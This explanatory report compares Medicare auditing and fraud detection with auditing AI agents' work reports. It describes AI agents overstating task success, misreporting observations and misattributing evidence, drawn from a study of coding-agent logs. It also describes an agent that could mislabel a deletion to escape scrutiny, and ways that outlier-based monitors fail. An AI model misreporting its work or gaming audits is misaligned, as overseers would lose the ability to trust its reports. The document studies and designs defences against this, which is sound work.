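A simple random sample is a poor way to find rare but serious failures. Suppose that the agent could delete customers' data or send payments in 100 of the 10,000 jobs, and that it falsely reported the outcome of ten of those 100. A random sample of 200 jobs would include two of the high-stakes jobs on average, and about 13% of the time it would include none. It would have only about an 18% chance of catching any of the ten false reports.

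The auditor could instead check all 100 high-stakes jobs and a random 100 of the other 9,900. The work is the same, but now the auditor is certain to examine the ten worst reports. Suppose the auditor also finds six false reports among the 100 routine jobs sampled. The raw count is 16 out of 200, or 8%, which overstates the overall rate because high-stakes jobs are overrepresented in the sample. To correct for this, the auditor counts each sampled routine job 99 times, since it represents 99 jobs. That gives an estimated 594 false reports among the routine jobs, plus ten among the high-stakes jobs, or about 6% overall.

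The auditor can then weight false reports by cost. If a false report costs $50,000 in a high-stakes job and $50 in a routine one, the ten serious cases account for $500,000 of damage and the 594 routine ones for about $30,000. An auditor who reported only the 6% rate would not show that ten cases caused nearly all the damage. CERT similarly measures errors in dollars, so an error on a long hospital stay counts for more than one on a short visit.

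One drawback is that the range for routine jobs widens to about 2.8% to 12.5%, because the sample includes only 100 of them. The auditor also has to sort jobs by something the agent does not control, such as the permissions it had, because an agent could otherwise put its own job in the wrong group by describing a deletion as routine tidying.

Sampling is not enough when even one failure would be unacceptable. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one report in 1,000 is false, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 jobs and find no false reports. If a company has only 100 such jobs a month, it should check them all, preferably before any payment goes out or data is lost.

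### How to choose and score the runs

Several features of CERT look worth copying, though nobody seems to have tested them as a package on agents.

The auditor should choose the jobs at random after the agents have sent their reports. A model is less likely to detect that it is being tested if nobody has yet decided which jobs to check. Random choice also avoids the bias in users' complaints, which leave out every false report that users believed. The sample has to be drawn from all the jobs, including the dull ones and those that nobody has looked at since.

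Auditors should write down the scoring rules before the audit begins. The OverclaimBench results depended heavily on whether silence about a gap counted as misleading, and an auditor who decides that after seeing the results can pick the rule that gives the result they want. Fixed rules also let auditors compare one month with the next.

Medicare's experience shows the danger of keeping a bad rule so that results can be compared across years. The inspector general's officials gave this reason for keeping their method after GAO had pointed out its weakness. When an auditor of AI agents finds a better rule, one option is to score the same sample under both rules, which shows how much of any change in the rate comes from the rule.

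Jobs with missing evidence need their own category. If the log of a subagent's work is missing, the auditor cannot tell whether the main agent's report was true. Counting the job as false would repeat the confusion in Medicare's headline rate, and counting it as true would reward gaps in the log. A company could state, for example, that 6% of the reports were false and that it could not verify another 4%.

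Most importantly, an audit must check the report against evidence that the reporter didn't write. CERT does this only in part, because the provider writes the medical record as well as the claim. An audit of agents can use the harness's log to come closer to the fraud audit that Sparrow wanted, with much less work than finding and interviewing patients. An auditor who instead asks the agent for a longer explanation of what it did is still relying on the agent's own account, just as CERT relies on the provider's records.

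Because logs are long, many auditors will use a model judge to read them. Its mistakes matter most when false reports are rare. Suppose the judge misses 20% of false reports and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 1% of reports are false, the judge will flag about 2.8% of all reports, and about seven in ten of those flags will be wrong. A person can estimate both error rates by rechecking a random sample of the judge's decisions, including some of the reports it passed. When a short program can check a report, for example by counting opened files, it is probably a better choice than a model judge.

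### Thousands of runs from one model

Medicare pays more than 1.2 million providers, by MedPAC's count. At most about 3% of them had a claim in the 2025 CERT sample, so the audit provides almost no information about any particular clinic. One clinic's honest billing is also little evidence that another clinic bills honestly.

Agents differ from clinics because thousands of runs may use the same model, instructions and tools, so an audit of 200 runs can reveal habits that are likely to appear in the others. If the auditor finds that the model falsely reports having read every file in very large folders, the company can check its other runs on large folders for the same problem. It may also be able to fix the problem everywhere with one change, which Medicare can't do by writing to a single clinic.

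The same fact makes failures less evenly spread. An overall rate of 6% could mean that the model misreports about one job in 17 whatever the work, or that it misreports 60% of the most difficult tenth of jobs and none of the rest. In the second case, the company's average would badly mislead a department that does only the difficult jobs.

Shared habits can also invalidate the Wilson range, depending on how the auditor draws the sample. If the auditor draws the 200 runs at random from all of the month's runs, the range holds for that month even though one model did all the work. The range does not hold if the auditor instead picks ten jobs and has the model attempt each one 20 times. If the model behaved identically on every attempt at a job, those 200 runs would provide only ten separate pieces of evidence.

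Real cases fall in between. Statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts at each job and *r* measures how alike those attempts are, from 0 (no more alike than attempts at different jobs) to 1 (identical). With 20 attempts at each job and an invented *r* of 0.3, 200 runs give about as much information as 30 independent ones. The range around 6% is then about 2% to 20%. Testers who want to know how a model will do on new work should generally add jobs before adding attempts.

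Even a precise error rate may not apply to a different kind of work. The rate for equipment suppliers is more than seven times the 3.2% rate for inpatient hospital care. Rates may differ even more between agent tasks. Claude Fable 5 made false claims at a high rate in OverclaimBench and at a very low rate in training, and neither rate would be a safe guess for an agent that books travel.

An agent's overall misreporting rate can change just because its mix of work changes. Suppose a model misreports 1% of short edits and 30% of long reviews. A company that gives it nine edits for every review will measure a rate of 3.9%. If managers, encouraged by that rate, then assign as many reviews as edits, the rate rises to 15.5%. They could have seen this risk by measuring a separate rate for each kind of job. HCFA's plan for CERT called for separate rates by category of benefit from the beginning.

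Rates also go out of date. The fiscal 2025 estimate covers claims from July 2023 to June 2024, and CMS published its fact sheet in January 2026, a year and a half after the last of those claims. Medicare can tolerate that delay because hospitals and doctors change their billing fairly slowly. A company might replace the model behind its agents several times in that period, so it should draw a new sample whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

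## Audits of inflated diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

CERT covers only traditional Medicare. More than half of Medicare's patients now belong to *Medicare Advantage*, in which the government pays private insurers a set amount per member. It pays more for sick members so that plans don't lose money by enrolling them. It determines who is sick mainly from the diagnoses that plans report, so a plan earns more if its reports make its members look sicker. Economists have probably measured upcoding better here than anywhere else in American health care.

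Medicare Advantage is also the closest comparison to an agent that does real work and then exaggerates it. The members exist and most have seen a doctor, but they may not be as ill as the plan reports.

### How a diagnosis changes a payment

Medicare calls the method *risk adjustment*. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Announces and Solicits Comments on Expanded RADV Audit Methodology* (2018) explains that CMS calculates a risk score reflecting each member's health by sorting diagnoses into groups called condition categories. The plan's payment rises or falls with the score.

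Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan receives $12,000 a year for a member with a score of 1.0. A 72-year-old woman starts with 0.4 for her age and sex. Diabetes adds 0.2, so her score is 0.6 and the plan receives $7,200. If the plan also reports heart failure, which adds 0.3, her score rises to 0.9 and the payment to $10,800. The heart failure diagnosis adds $3,600 a year, and the plan must report it every year to keep receiving the money.

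### Estimates of extra coding

Upcoding is hard to measure because nobody has an independent list of who is really ill. *Upcoding* (2020), by Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton, avoids this problem by tracking how a county's average risk score, across both private and traditional Medicare, changed as more of its residents joined private plans.

In a hypothetical county, people in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare are equally healthy, but the plans' reporting gives their members an average risk score of 1.10, while everyone else averages 1.00. The county's average is 1.02 when 20% of residents are in plans and 1.04 when 40% are. Switching coverage made nobody sicker, so the increase must come from how plans record diagnoses. Geruso and Layton estimated that plan members' scores were 6% to 16% higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare. The gap was larger where insurers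 and doctors were more closely integrated, which fits the idea that an insurer needs doctors' cooperation to record more diagnoses.

The method assumes that residents' health did not change in step with enrolment in private plans. The data come from the years after 2006, when Medicare Advantage was much smaller, so the estimate may not apply to today's plans.

MedPAC compares risk scores in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, adjusts for differences in age, sex and similar characteristics, and attributes the remaining gap to coding. In its March 2025 report, it projected that plans' scores that year would be about 10% higher than those of comparable people in traditional Medicare, at a cost of about $40 billion. This projection already accounts for the 5.9% cut that CMS makes to every plan's scores to offset heavier coding. The current figure is probably lower. According to Healthcare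 Dive, a revised payment model intended to reduce upcoding was phased in from 2024 to 2026.

If healthier people tend to choose private plans, MedPAC's method will understate the effect of coding, because those members would have had lower scores anyway. MedPAC estimates this selection separately, and insurers object to its analysis. The commission's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the work at an insurers' event in September 2026 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*). Still, the two estimates of coding rest on different assumptions, and both find a substantial gap.

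Some of the extra diagnoses come from *chart reviews*, in which a plan searches members' old medical records for conditions that nobody reported at the time. Traditional Medicare has no equivalent. Healthcare Dive cites a MedPAC estimate that chart reviews led to $24 billion in overpayments in 2023.

### Checking diagnoses against the chart

CMS audits plans through a programme called *risk adjustment data validation* (RADV). The auditors choose some of a plan's members, and the plan sends medical records to support the diagnoses that raised its payments for those members. If the coders who read the records find no support for the heart failure diagnosis in the example, CMS recalculates the woman's score without it and the plan owes $3,600.

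In the older audits, CMS typically sampled up to 201 members from each contract (an agreement with an insurer to run one or more plans), with a third from each of three bands of risk score. Health Law Advisor reports that for payment years 2011 to 2017, CMS limited recovery to the overpayments it found for the members it checked.

That gave plans little reason to worry about audits. In a contract with 10,000 members, an audit of 201 members checked about one in 50. Even if CMS audited the contract, a plan that reported a false diagnosis worth $3,000 would repay about $60 on average.

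CMS has since tried to make the audits more effective, partly by looking where it expected to find errors. National Law Review's *CMS Issuing First Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audit Notices for PY2018* describes a focus on contracts that statistical models identify as most likely to involve improper payments. CMS also focused on the members with the largest predicted errors. The health department's inspector general runs targeted audits as well, looking for diagnoses that seem doubtful from the claims alone, such as an acute stroke that appears on one doctor's claim with no matching hospital claim. According to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026), the inspector general reported in September 2026 that two plans had received almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

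The other way was to do many more audits. In May 2025 CMS announced plans to audit every eligible contract each year, about 550 instead of about 60. It would check between 35 and 200 records per plan, depending on the plan's size, and expand its team of coders from 40 to about 2,000. CMS was already years behind. EY (2026) reports that CMS expected to begin its audits for payment year 2020 by February 2026, and that it still planned to buy an AI tool to help its coders.

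### From a sample to a repayment demand

*Extrapolation* means using the error found in a random sample of claims or members to estimate the error in the whole group. Suppose CMS draws 200 members at random from a contract of 10,000 and finds that it overpaid the plan by $3,000 for each of 20 of them. The sample contains $60,000 of overpayments, an average of $300 per member, so the best estimate for all 10,000 members is $3 million.

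That estimate could easily be too high, since another sample might have contained 14 overpaid members instead of 20. An auditor can allow for this by demanding the lower end of a range:

*N* × (*x̄* − *z* × *s*/√*n*)

Here *N* is the number of members, *x̄* is the average overpayment in the sample, *s* measures how much overpayments vary between members (about $900 in this case), *n* is the sample size, and *z* sets how cautious the estimate is. Using a *z* of 1.645, which gives the lower end of a 90% confidence interval, lowers the average from $300 to about $195.

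| Basis for repayment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Only the members in the sample | $60,000 |
| Best estimate for all members | $3 million |
| Lower end of a 90% range | about $1.95 million |
| Lower end of a 99% range | about $1.36 million |

The inspector general uses the lower end of the 90% range, which exceeds the true total only about 5% of the time. The best estimate would exceed it about half the time, and a plan could fairly object to repaying money it may not owe. Using the lower end also means that a smaller sample, which widens the range, reduces the amount the auditor can demand. If CMS had checked 1,000 members and found the same error rate, it could have demanded about $2.5 million.

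The disadvantage of using a lower bound is that the government usually recovers less than plans owe. It is also the wrong figure for anyone who only wants to know how large the problem is.

Projecting from a targeted sample needs more care. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of the 10,000 members as doubtful, and auditors check 200 of those and find a $3,000 overpayment for each of 80 members. This is a much better use of their time, because the same number of checks has found $240,000 instead of $60,000. The average is now $1,200 per member checked, which projects to $1.2 million across the flagged members. Projecting it onto all 10,000 and demanding $12 million would be a serious mistake, because the auditors checked only members flagged as unusual and learned nothing about the other 9,000.

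People who audit agents can target their checks and extrapolate from the results in much the same way, as long as they stay within one kind of work. A payer demanding money should use the lower end of the estimated range so that it doesn't overestimate the error, but a user deciding whether to rely on unchecked reports should usually plan around the upper end to avoid underestimating it.

### The dispute over extrapolation

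CMS (2023) adopted a rule allowing it to extrapolate from audit samples, starting with payment year 2018. The rule did not commit CMS to a particular way of choosing the sample or projecting from it, according to JD Supra's *CMS’s Final Rule on Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation*. That let CMS fit the method to each audit, but American Action Forum, a policy institute, objected that this flexibility could lead to arbitrary decisions.

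The larger dispute was over the *fee-for-service adjuster*, which the rule left out. Avalere (2022) describes the adjuster as a permissible level of error from unsupported diagnoses. Under a 2012 policy, CMS would have recovered only the errors above that level.

The case for an allowance comes from how CMS sets its prices. CMS uses traditional Medicare's claims to estimate how much each diagnosis adds to the cost of care, and some diagnoses on those claims are unsupported too. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have diabetes on their claims, but only 80 have the disease, and each of those 80 costs an extra $5,000. The average extra cost per recorded case is $4,000, so CMS pays plans that amount for each one. A plan with the same error rate receives $400,000 for 100 recorded cases, which equals the extra cost of its 80 real cases. If an audit then takes back the money for the other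 20, the plan has $320,000 to cover $400,000 of care.

The logic seems sound, but it justifies an allowance only as large as the errors' real effect on prices. CMS said in 2018 that its study had found no systematic effect on payments to plans. Insurers submitted analyses criticising the study. WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025) says the final rule dropped both the study and the adjuster, and relied on the legal argument that audits did not need the adjuster.

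Humana, one of the largest insurers in the programme, sued. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because CMS had changed its reasoning too much between the proposal and the final version, according to a case summary by Midpage (2025). The court also found that insurers had relied on the earlier policy. The decision was about procedure, so it left open whether CMS needs an adjuster. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that some insurers had already repaid extrapolated amounts under the rule.

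The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, in November 2025. Economists and health policy scholars filed a brief on the government's side in March 2026. In late May, Humana filed its response and an insurers' trade group supported it. Georgetown Law lists no later filings.

CMS then proposed new audit rules on 16 November 2026, as part of its wider fraud proposal. CMS estimates that the audit changes could bring in an average of about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The changes are not yet final, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The wider proposal would also require Medicare Advantage plans to report providers they suspect of fraud, according to Vaidya.

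### Diagnoses that are documented but still inflate payment

The main weakness of RADV audits is that they check only whether the medical record supports a diagnosis. A supported diagnosis can still raise the payment by far more than the condition costs to treat, and winning the right to extrapolate would not change that.

Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have a kidney condition. Forty have severe cases that cost an extra $6,000 each, and 60 have mild cases that cost an extra $1,000 each. Doctors in traditional Medicare mostly don't earn more by listing every condition, so suppose they record only the 40 severe cases. CMS then calculates an extra cost of roughly $6,000 per recorded case and pays plans that much for each member with the diagnosis. A plan with 100 similar members records every case, so it receives about $600,000 for members whose condition adds $300,000 to its costs.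 An auditor who read all 100 charts would find every diagnosis supported.

In this example the plan has told the truth about every member, but that doesn't make the payment right, because CMS set the price using records that left out the mild cases. Plans often argue in their defence that fuller coding can give a more accurate picture of a patient's health, and that the incomplete records are the ones in traditional Medicare. That may well be right in many cases, and a complete list of conditions could also help a doctor treat the patient. Geruso and Layton's estimate, like MedPAC's, measures how differently the two systems record illness, and does not show how much of the difference comes from exaggeration.

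The 5.9% cut to every plan's scores is a crude answer to this problem. It recovers some of the money without anyone having to decide which diagnoses are exaggerated, but it takes the same percentage from a plan that codes modestly as from one that searches every old chart for more diagnoses. Similarly, a user who discounted every AI agent's report by a fixed amount would avoid having to decide which reports are exaggerated, but would discount accurate reports as much as inflated ones.

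An auditor could learn more by asking how severe the condition was and whether anybody treated it. To answer those questions, the auditor needs to apply the same severity standard to everyone, and somebody has to set that standard before the plans report.

### Coding agents that overstate real work

A coding agent's passing tests can serve much like a chart that supports a diagnosis. They may be real and still not support everything the agent reports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of gap in software developers' sessions with agents, drawn from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers had agreed to share.

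The researchers began with 1,221 misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had identified. They kept the cases in which a developer challenged something in the agent's report and the agent then admitted the problem, which gave them 395 disputed claims. They compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done. The record was too incomplete to settle 56 of the claims. Two researchers independently sorted the other 339 into types, with fairly good agreement.

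| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | It stated an unproven guess about silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | It reported that a new version was running well, using a check of the old one |

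The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken, the nearest equivalent to billing for a phantom service. Far more often, the agent did real work but overstated what it achieved. In 110 claims, it reported finishing a job when some required part was missing or still wrong. In 71, the software did not work under a condition the agent had promised to handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. One agent, for example, tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

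The way the researchers found these cases probably exaggerates the imbalance. A developer will notice a plugin that hangs but may never find out that an agent skipped 59 files in a security audit. The categories therefore describe problems that developers caught and agents admitted.

To estimate how common the problem was, the researchers drew a separate random sample of sessions and examined one report from each. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 contained three or more. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels. This figure does not depend on developers' complaints, but like Medicare's improper payment rate, it combines claims that were wrong with claims the agent had not done enough to justify. The logs come from early adopters working on public code, so rates in a company's private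 projects might be quite different.

### The missing indexes

One case shows how easily passing tests can mislead. A developer asked an agent to ensure that a database's tables always had the same set of indexes, whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. An index is a lookup structure that helps a database find records quickly. The agent wrote the code and reported "All tasks complete" after two tests comparing the indexes passed.

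The code first checked the table's key, which identifies each record or links it to another table. If the key already combined several columns, as the new design required, the code stopped before making sure the indexes existed. A table with the right kind of key but missing indexes would therefore have stayed without them. The tests had not shown what would happen to such a table.

An auditor who asked for evidence behind the report would have received the code and two passing tests, all of them real. Accepting the report on that evidence would be like asking a plan for a patient's chart, finding the diagnosis in it and approving the payment without checking how severe the illness was.

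### How well a detector worked

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and compare each with the log of the work. It checks for the patterns in their table and has access only to events from before the agent delivered its report. They compared it with a simpler method in which the same model could search the log but received only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

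The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports in the random sample. FaithDetector found 87.0% of the claims that the researchers had labelled unfaithful, against 59.7% for the simpler method. 90.9% of its alarms were correct, against 78.8% for the simpler method. These rates imply that the sample contained about 480 unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught roughly 420 of them and raised about 40 false alarms, while the simpler method caught about 290 and raised about 80 false alarms.

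This large improvement suggests that checking a report claim by claim works better than asking for a general opinion, but doesn't prove it, because the two methods differed in several ways at once. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes, in which case its true accuracy would be lower.

In one report, an agent described a list with infinite scrolling, but FaithDetector found that the user had to press a "Load more" button. In another, it flagged that nobody had confirmed the existence of a file that an installation program normally creates, but the researchers accepted the agent's claim. Users of the detector would have to deal with a few flags like the second one, but that would probably take less time than discovering the real problems later. In the cases that developers had challenged, resolving the problem took a median of three further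 messages from the developer and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time.

### Writing down the requirements first

A detector like this starts from the claims in the report. If the agent never mentions a requirement, there may be no claim to check, and a vague claim such as "all tasks complete" leaves the detector to work out what the tasks were. A user can avoid this by listing the requirements before the agent starts and asking for evidence on each one. For the database job, the list might have looked like this:

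| Requirement | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| A new table has every required index | Create a table and list its indexes |
| A rebuilt table has them | Rebuild a table and list its indexes |
| A recovered table has them | Recover a table and list its indexes |
| A table that already has the right key gets any missing indexes | Remove the indexes from such a table, run the code and list them again |

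The last line would have exposed the fault. Two passing tests look like much weaker evidence for "all tasks complete" when read beside a list with a line that neither test covers.

The list of requirements, like an audit's scoring rules, has to be written first. Otherwise the user may be tempted to define the job as whatever the tests covered. The agent could help draft the list, but someone else should approve it, and the agent should not be able to shorten it quietly. If the user finds midway that a requirement makes no sense, they can change it and record the change.

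One difficulty with a requirement list is that someone has to think of its last line. A developer who had foreseen that a table might have the right key but no indexes might have warned the agent even without a list. Asking a second agent to suggest awkward conditions before the work begins may help, although Yang and colleagues did not test this or requirement lists in general. Lists also suit some work better than others. It is easy to specify which indexes a table needs, but much harder to specify what would make a market analysis thorough.

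The list should allow "not checked" as an answer, because the agents Guo and colleagues tested hid fewer failures when they had room to mention them. Yang and colleagues suggest that a good report should state what the agent tested, under what conditions, and what remains to be checked. Under that standard, the agent would have reported that the plugin started with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it with the real program.

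An agent that loses marks for every false claim but gains none for true ones could learn to claim almost nothing. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by giving an evaluator an overstated report, an accurate one and an overly cautious one on the same work. The evaluator should score the work the same each time and give the accurate report the best score for reporting. One of their agents said it had added an explanatory label in seven places on a website, but it had missed one. The most useful correction would keep the six correct claims and name the place that still needed a label.

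## The catheter scheme and the search for unusual billing

Comparing every claim in a report with the record takes time, even for software like FaithDetector. Medicare handles about three million claims a day, and GAO noted in March 2026 that reviewers generally check the medical records behind fewer than 1% of them before payment. CMS therefore needs a quick way to decide which claims to check, such as searching billing data for patterns that honest providers rarely produce. Such a search helped stop most of the Medicare payments in an alleged $10.6 billion fraud involving urinary catheters.

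### Catheters that nobody received

The IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025) describes the case against eleven people in New York accused of belonging to a criminal organisation based in Russia and elsewhere. Prosecutors announced the charges in June 2025, after an investigation called Operation Gold Rush. The organisation allegedly bought dozens of American medical supply companies that could already bill Medicare, paid foreign nationals and others to pose as the owners, and created false company records to hide who was in control. It then allegedly billed for catheters and other equipment in the names of more than a million Americans whose identities it had stolen.

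Buying an existing supplier avoided the checks that a new one faces. New owners must tell CMS about the purchase, but the organisation allegedly bought more than 30 suppliers without doing so, according to *The Nation’s Challenge to Combat Durable Medical Equipment Fraud in Medicare* (2026), a paper by the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG). No doctor had ordered the equipment, and no patient received it.

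The Justice Department's announcement, in CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), gives these amounts:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| The suppliers billed Medicare | $10.6 billion |
| Medicare was due to pay | about $4.45 billion |
| Medicare paid | about $41 million |
| Supplemental insurers paid | about $900 million |
| Investigators had seized by June 2025 | about $27.7 million |

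Medicare paid less than 1% of what it was due to pay, because CMS suspended payments to the suppliers. But most patients in traditional Medicare also have supplemental insurance for their share of the bill, which is 20% for medical equipment, and some of those insurers kept paying. GAO explains that Medicare kept processing a suspended supplier's claims as usual and withheld only the payment. The claims therefore appeared as approved in the system that connects Medicare with the supplemental insurers. CMS did not start sending those insurers regular lists of suspended suppliers until December 2025.

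Private insurers estimated their losses at tens of millions of dollars, far below the Justice Department's figure, but GAOaskedthem about 15 suppliers, while the Justice Department counted the whole alleged network. If the Justice Department is right, supplemental insurers supplied about 96% of the money that reached the organisation. A company that monitors AI agents could make a similar mistake if it flagged a completion report as doubtful but left the job marked "complete" in the system that other teams use.

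### Who noticed, and how long action took

The Justice Department credits its own data analysts and their partners with spotting the billing, while the inspector general credits his office and CMS. GAO found that many private supplemental insurers had also identified suppliers in the scheme through their own checks, and that some had stopped paying. These accounts don't make clear who spotted the billing first.

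The investigation began in 2023, according to Axios' *DOJ boasts record-breaking $14.6B health fraud "takedown"* (2025). During 2023 and 2024, CMS suspended payments to 15 suppliers that had tried to bill more than $4 billion for catheters, and it later revoked their enrolment. When prosecutors announced criminal charges in mid-2025, seven of the eleven New York defendants were still at large, and the allegations had not gone to trial.

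CMS could act much sooner than the prosecutors because it needed only credible suspicion to suspend payment. Even so, when law enforcement shut down its companies, the organisation allegedly bought new ones to replace them, recruited new owners and stole more identities.

Similar billing has continued since the charges. In September 2026, CMS said it would block 11 more equipment suppliers from receiving certain Medicare payments because of more than $3.4 billion in suspect billing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS puts more pressure on DME suppliers as part of anti-fraud push*. None of the 11 had filed a claim before 2025, and CMS said they had billed for equipment for dead patients. If CMS is right, some suppliers still seem to think fairly crude versions of the scheme are worth trying.

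### The Fraud Prevention System

Since 2011, CMS has searched for suspicious billing with software called the Fraud Prevention System. It gives each provider a risk score based on its billing, and sends leads to five regional contractors that investigate possible fraud. The contractors decide which leads to open cases on. After investigating, a contractor can recommend that CMS suspend payment or revoke the provider's enrolment. If it finds evidence of fraud, it refers the case to the inspector general.

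The contractors also build their own models, some of which run every day. GAO's March 2026 account describes several kinds of model:

- Some look for a sudden rise in billing, as when a small supplier starts to claim for thousands of catheters.
- Some compare a provider with others in the same specialty or area.
- Some compare the provider's location with where its patients live.
- Some map links between providers, which can expose companies that are working together.
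- Some apply a fixed limit, such as 24 hours of care in one day.

Timing matters because some companies run what investigators call "bust-out" schemes, billing for as much as they can before anyone reacts. In one case, a home health company billed $2.8 million in two months for services it never provided and sent the money abroad. Since 2023, CMS and some of its contractors have run their models earlier so they can see a jump in billing before Medicare pays.

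The models generally assess a provider's overall pattern. CMS officials told GAO that the agency has no authority to deny an individual claim based on data analysis alone. That restriction seems sensible because a high score justifies an investigation but does not prove that any particular patient went without a catheter.

CMS's savings figures leave it unclear how much the Fraud Prevention System contributes. The agency estimates that its contractors' fraud cases prevented $11.9 billion in payments in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Only about $2.1 billion of that came from cases in which the system helped to develop the lead, and CMS includes cases where the system's information later made no real difference. Around $7 billion came from 2024 revocations not linked to the system, and CMS officials said most of this involved the catheter scheme. The contractors' own models or tips from elsewhere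 may have supplied those leads. CMS also has to project how much a supplier would have gone on to bill, and GAO did not independently check the agency's estimates.

### How a fraudster gets through enrolment

Searching for unusual billing would be easier if fewer fraudulent suppliers could bill at all. In November 2026, GAO warned that equipment suppliers could get around Medicare's screening of new enrolments. CMS already knew of a weakness in this screening but had not assessed it as a fraud risk. Wolfson (2026), in *GAO Report Says CMS Should Do More Vs. Medicare Fraud*, lists four recommendations, including finishing draft risk assessments and regularly assessing fraud risks across the whole programme. The health department agreed with three of the four.

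The inspector general's paper explains how some existing safeguards fail. Inspectors visit at fairly predictable times, so a fraudster can make an empty office look like a working business for the day. Most suppliers must post a $50,000 surety bond, but buying one typically costs only about $1,500, which is trivial beside a billion-dollar scheme. Applicants who use paper forms avoid some of the identity checks in the online system. CMS also has no single data source that would reveal a change of owner.

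CMS responded that it had already acted on most of the inspector general's suggestions. In February 2026 it began a six-month pause on enrolling new medical supply companies, which also covered changes in majority ownership. It said it would address many of the remaining suggestions in a wider anti-fraud rule, which it had proposed by the time HomeCare published *CMS CRUSH Proposed Rule Aims to Further Target Fraud Across Medicare, Medicaid* (2026).

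When a company secretly changes hands, its years of ordinary billing are an unreliable guide to how the new owner will bill. An agent's record can mislead in the same way if the model behind it changes but the agent keeps its name.

### Days with more than 24 hours

An auditor can check claims against the 24-hour limit in a day without knowing what billing is normal. If a doctor bills for 60 consultations in a day and each usually takes 25 minutes, the claims imply 25 hours of work. No single claim is suspicious, but they can't all be accurate.

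The economists Hanming Fang and Qing Gong applied the same reasoning to weekly hours in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked* (2017). They flagged doctors whose billed services implied working more than 100 hours a week. In a 2020 comment, to which they replied, Brett Matsumoto argued that the aggregated data they used could overstate how many services a doctor had performed.

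An impossible total is convincing evidence of a false claim only if the count behind it is accurate. Medicare sometimes allows a doctor to bill for work by supervised staff, so 25 hours of consultations in one day could be real work by two people. An auditor who assumed the doctor worked alone would make the same kind of mistake as one who counted the files an AI agent had opened but overlooked those opened by its subagents.

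### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose Medicare has 10,000 equipment suppliers and 100 of them are fraudulent. A model flags 80 of the fraudulent suppliers and only 5% of the honest ones. But 5% of 9,900 is 495, so 86% of the 575 suppliers it flags are honest.

The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of fraudulent suppliers flagged ÷ share of honest suppliers flagged)

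Before the flag, the odds that a supplier is fraudulent are 1 to 99. A fraudulent supplier is 16 times as likely as an honest one to trigger the flag (80% versus 5%), so the odds become 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%.

A second check can give investigators a far better list to work through. Suppose they look at whether the doctors named on a supplier's claims had ever treated the patients, and this raises doubts about 75% of the flagged fraudulent suppliers and 10% of the flagged honest ones. The odds of fraud rise by another factor of 7.5, to 120 to 99, leaving 60 fraudulent suppliers and about 50 honest ones.

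The second check helps this much only if it fails for different reasons from the first. A supplier that has just won a large contract might trigger one alarm for a jump in billing and another for a jump in new patients. The second alarm would add little, because the contract explains both jumps.

### How to avoid looking unusual

Fraudsters change their methods once they learn what investigators look for. Some of CMS's checks flag equipment orders from doctors who had no previous relationship with the patient. According to HHS-OIG, fraudsters began buying lists that matched patients with their doctors and putting the right doctor's name on each claim. Contractors told GAO that a scheme may move to a different product or another part of the country after investigators notice it.

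A supplier can also keep its billing close to the average. If similar suppliers bill for about 30 knee braces a month, one that bills for 32 and delivers none will look ordinary. Staying near the average limits how much each company can steal, but a larger organisation can make up for this with more companies. Suppose a model flags any supplier whose monthly billing rises by more than $1 million. One company that suddenly bills $36 million will stand out, while 40 companies billing $900,000 each will not, unless someone notices that they share patients, addresses or bank accounts.

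In a bust-out, by contrast, the company makes no attempt to look normal, and its owners try to move the money before anyone can finish a review.

Comparison with peers also fails when the peers do the same thing. The inspector general notes that fraudulent equipment suppliers can cluster in particular postal areas and even buildings. If a model compares each supplier with its neighbours, they may all look typical. Similarly, a Medicare Advantage plan that searches old charts for extra diagnoses will not stand out if most other plans do so too.

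Anyone who plans to monitor agents by looking for odd runs faces a serious problem, because comparing runs cannot reveal a bad habit that most of them share. In OverclaimBench, 67.9% of runs left at least one file unopened, so a monitor that compared each run with the others would have had more reason to flag an agent for reading every file than for skipping a few. Such a monitor could still catch the agent that opened one file out of 240.

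### False success in customer service

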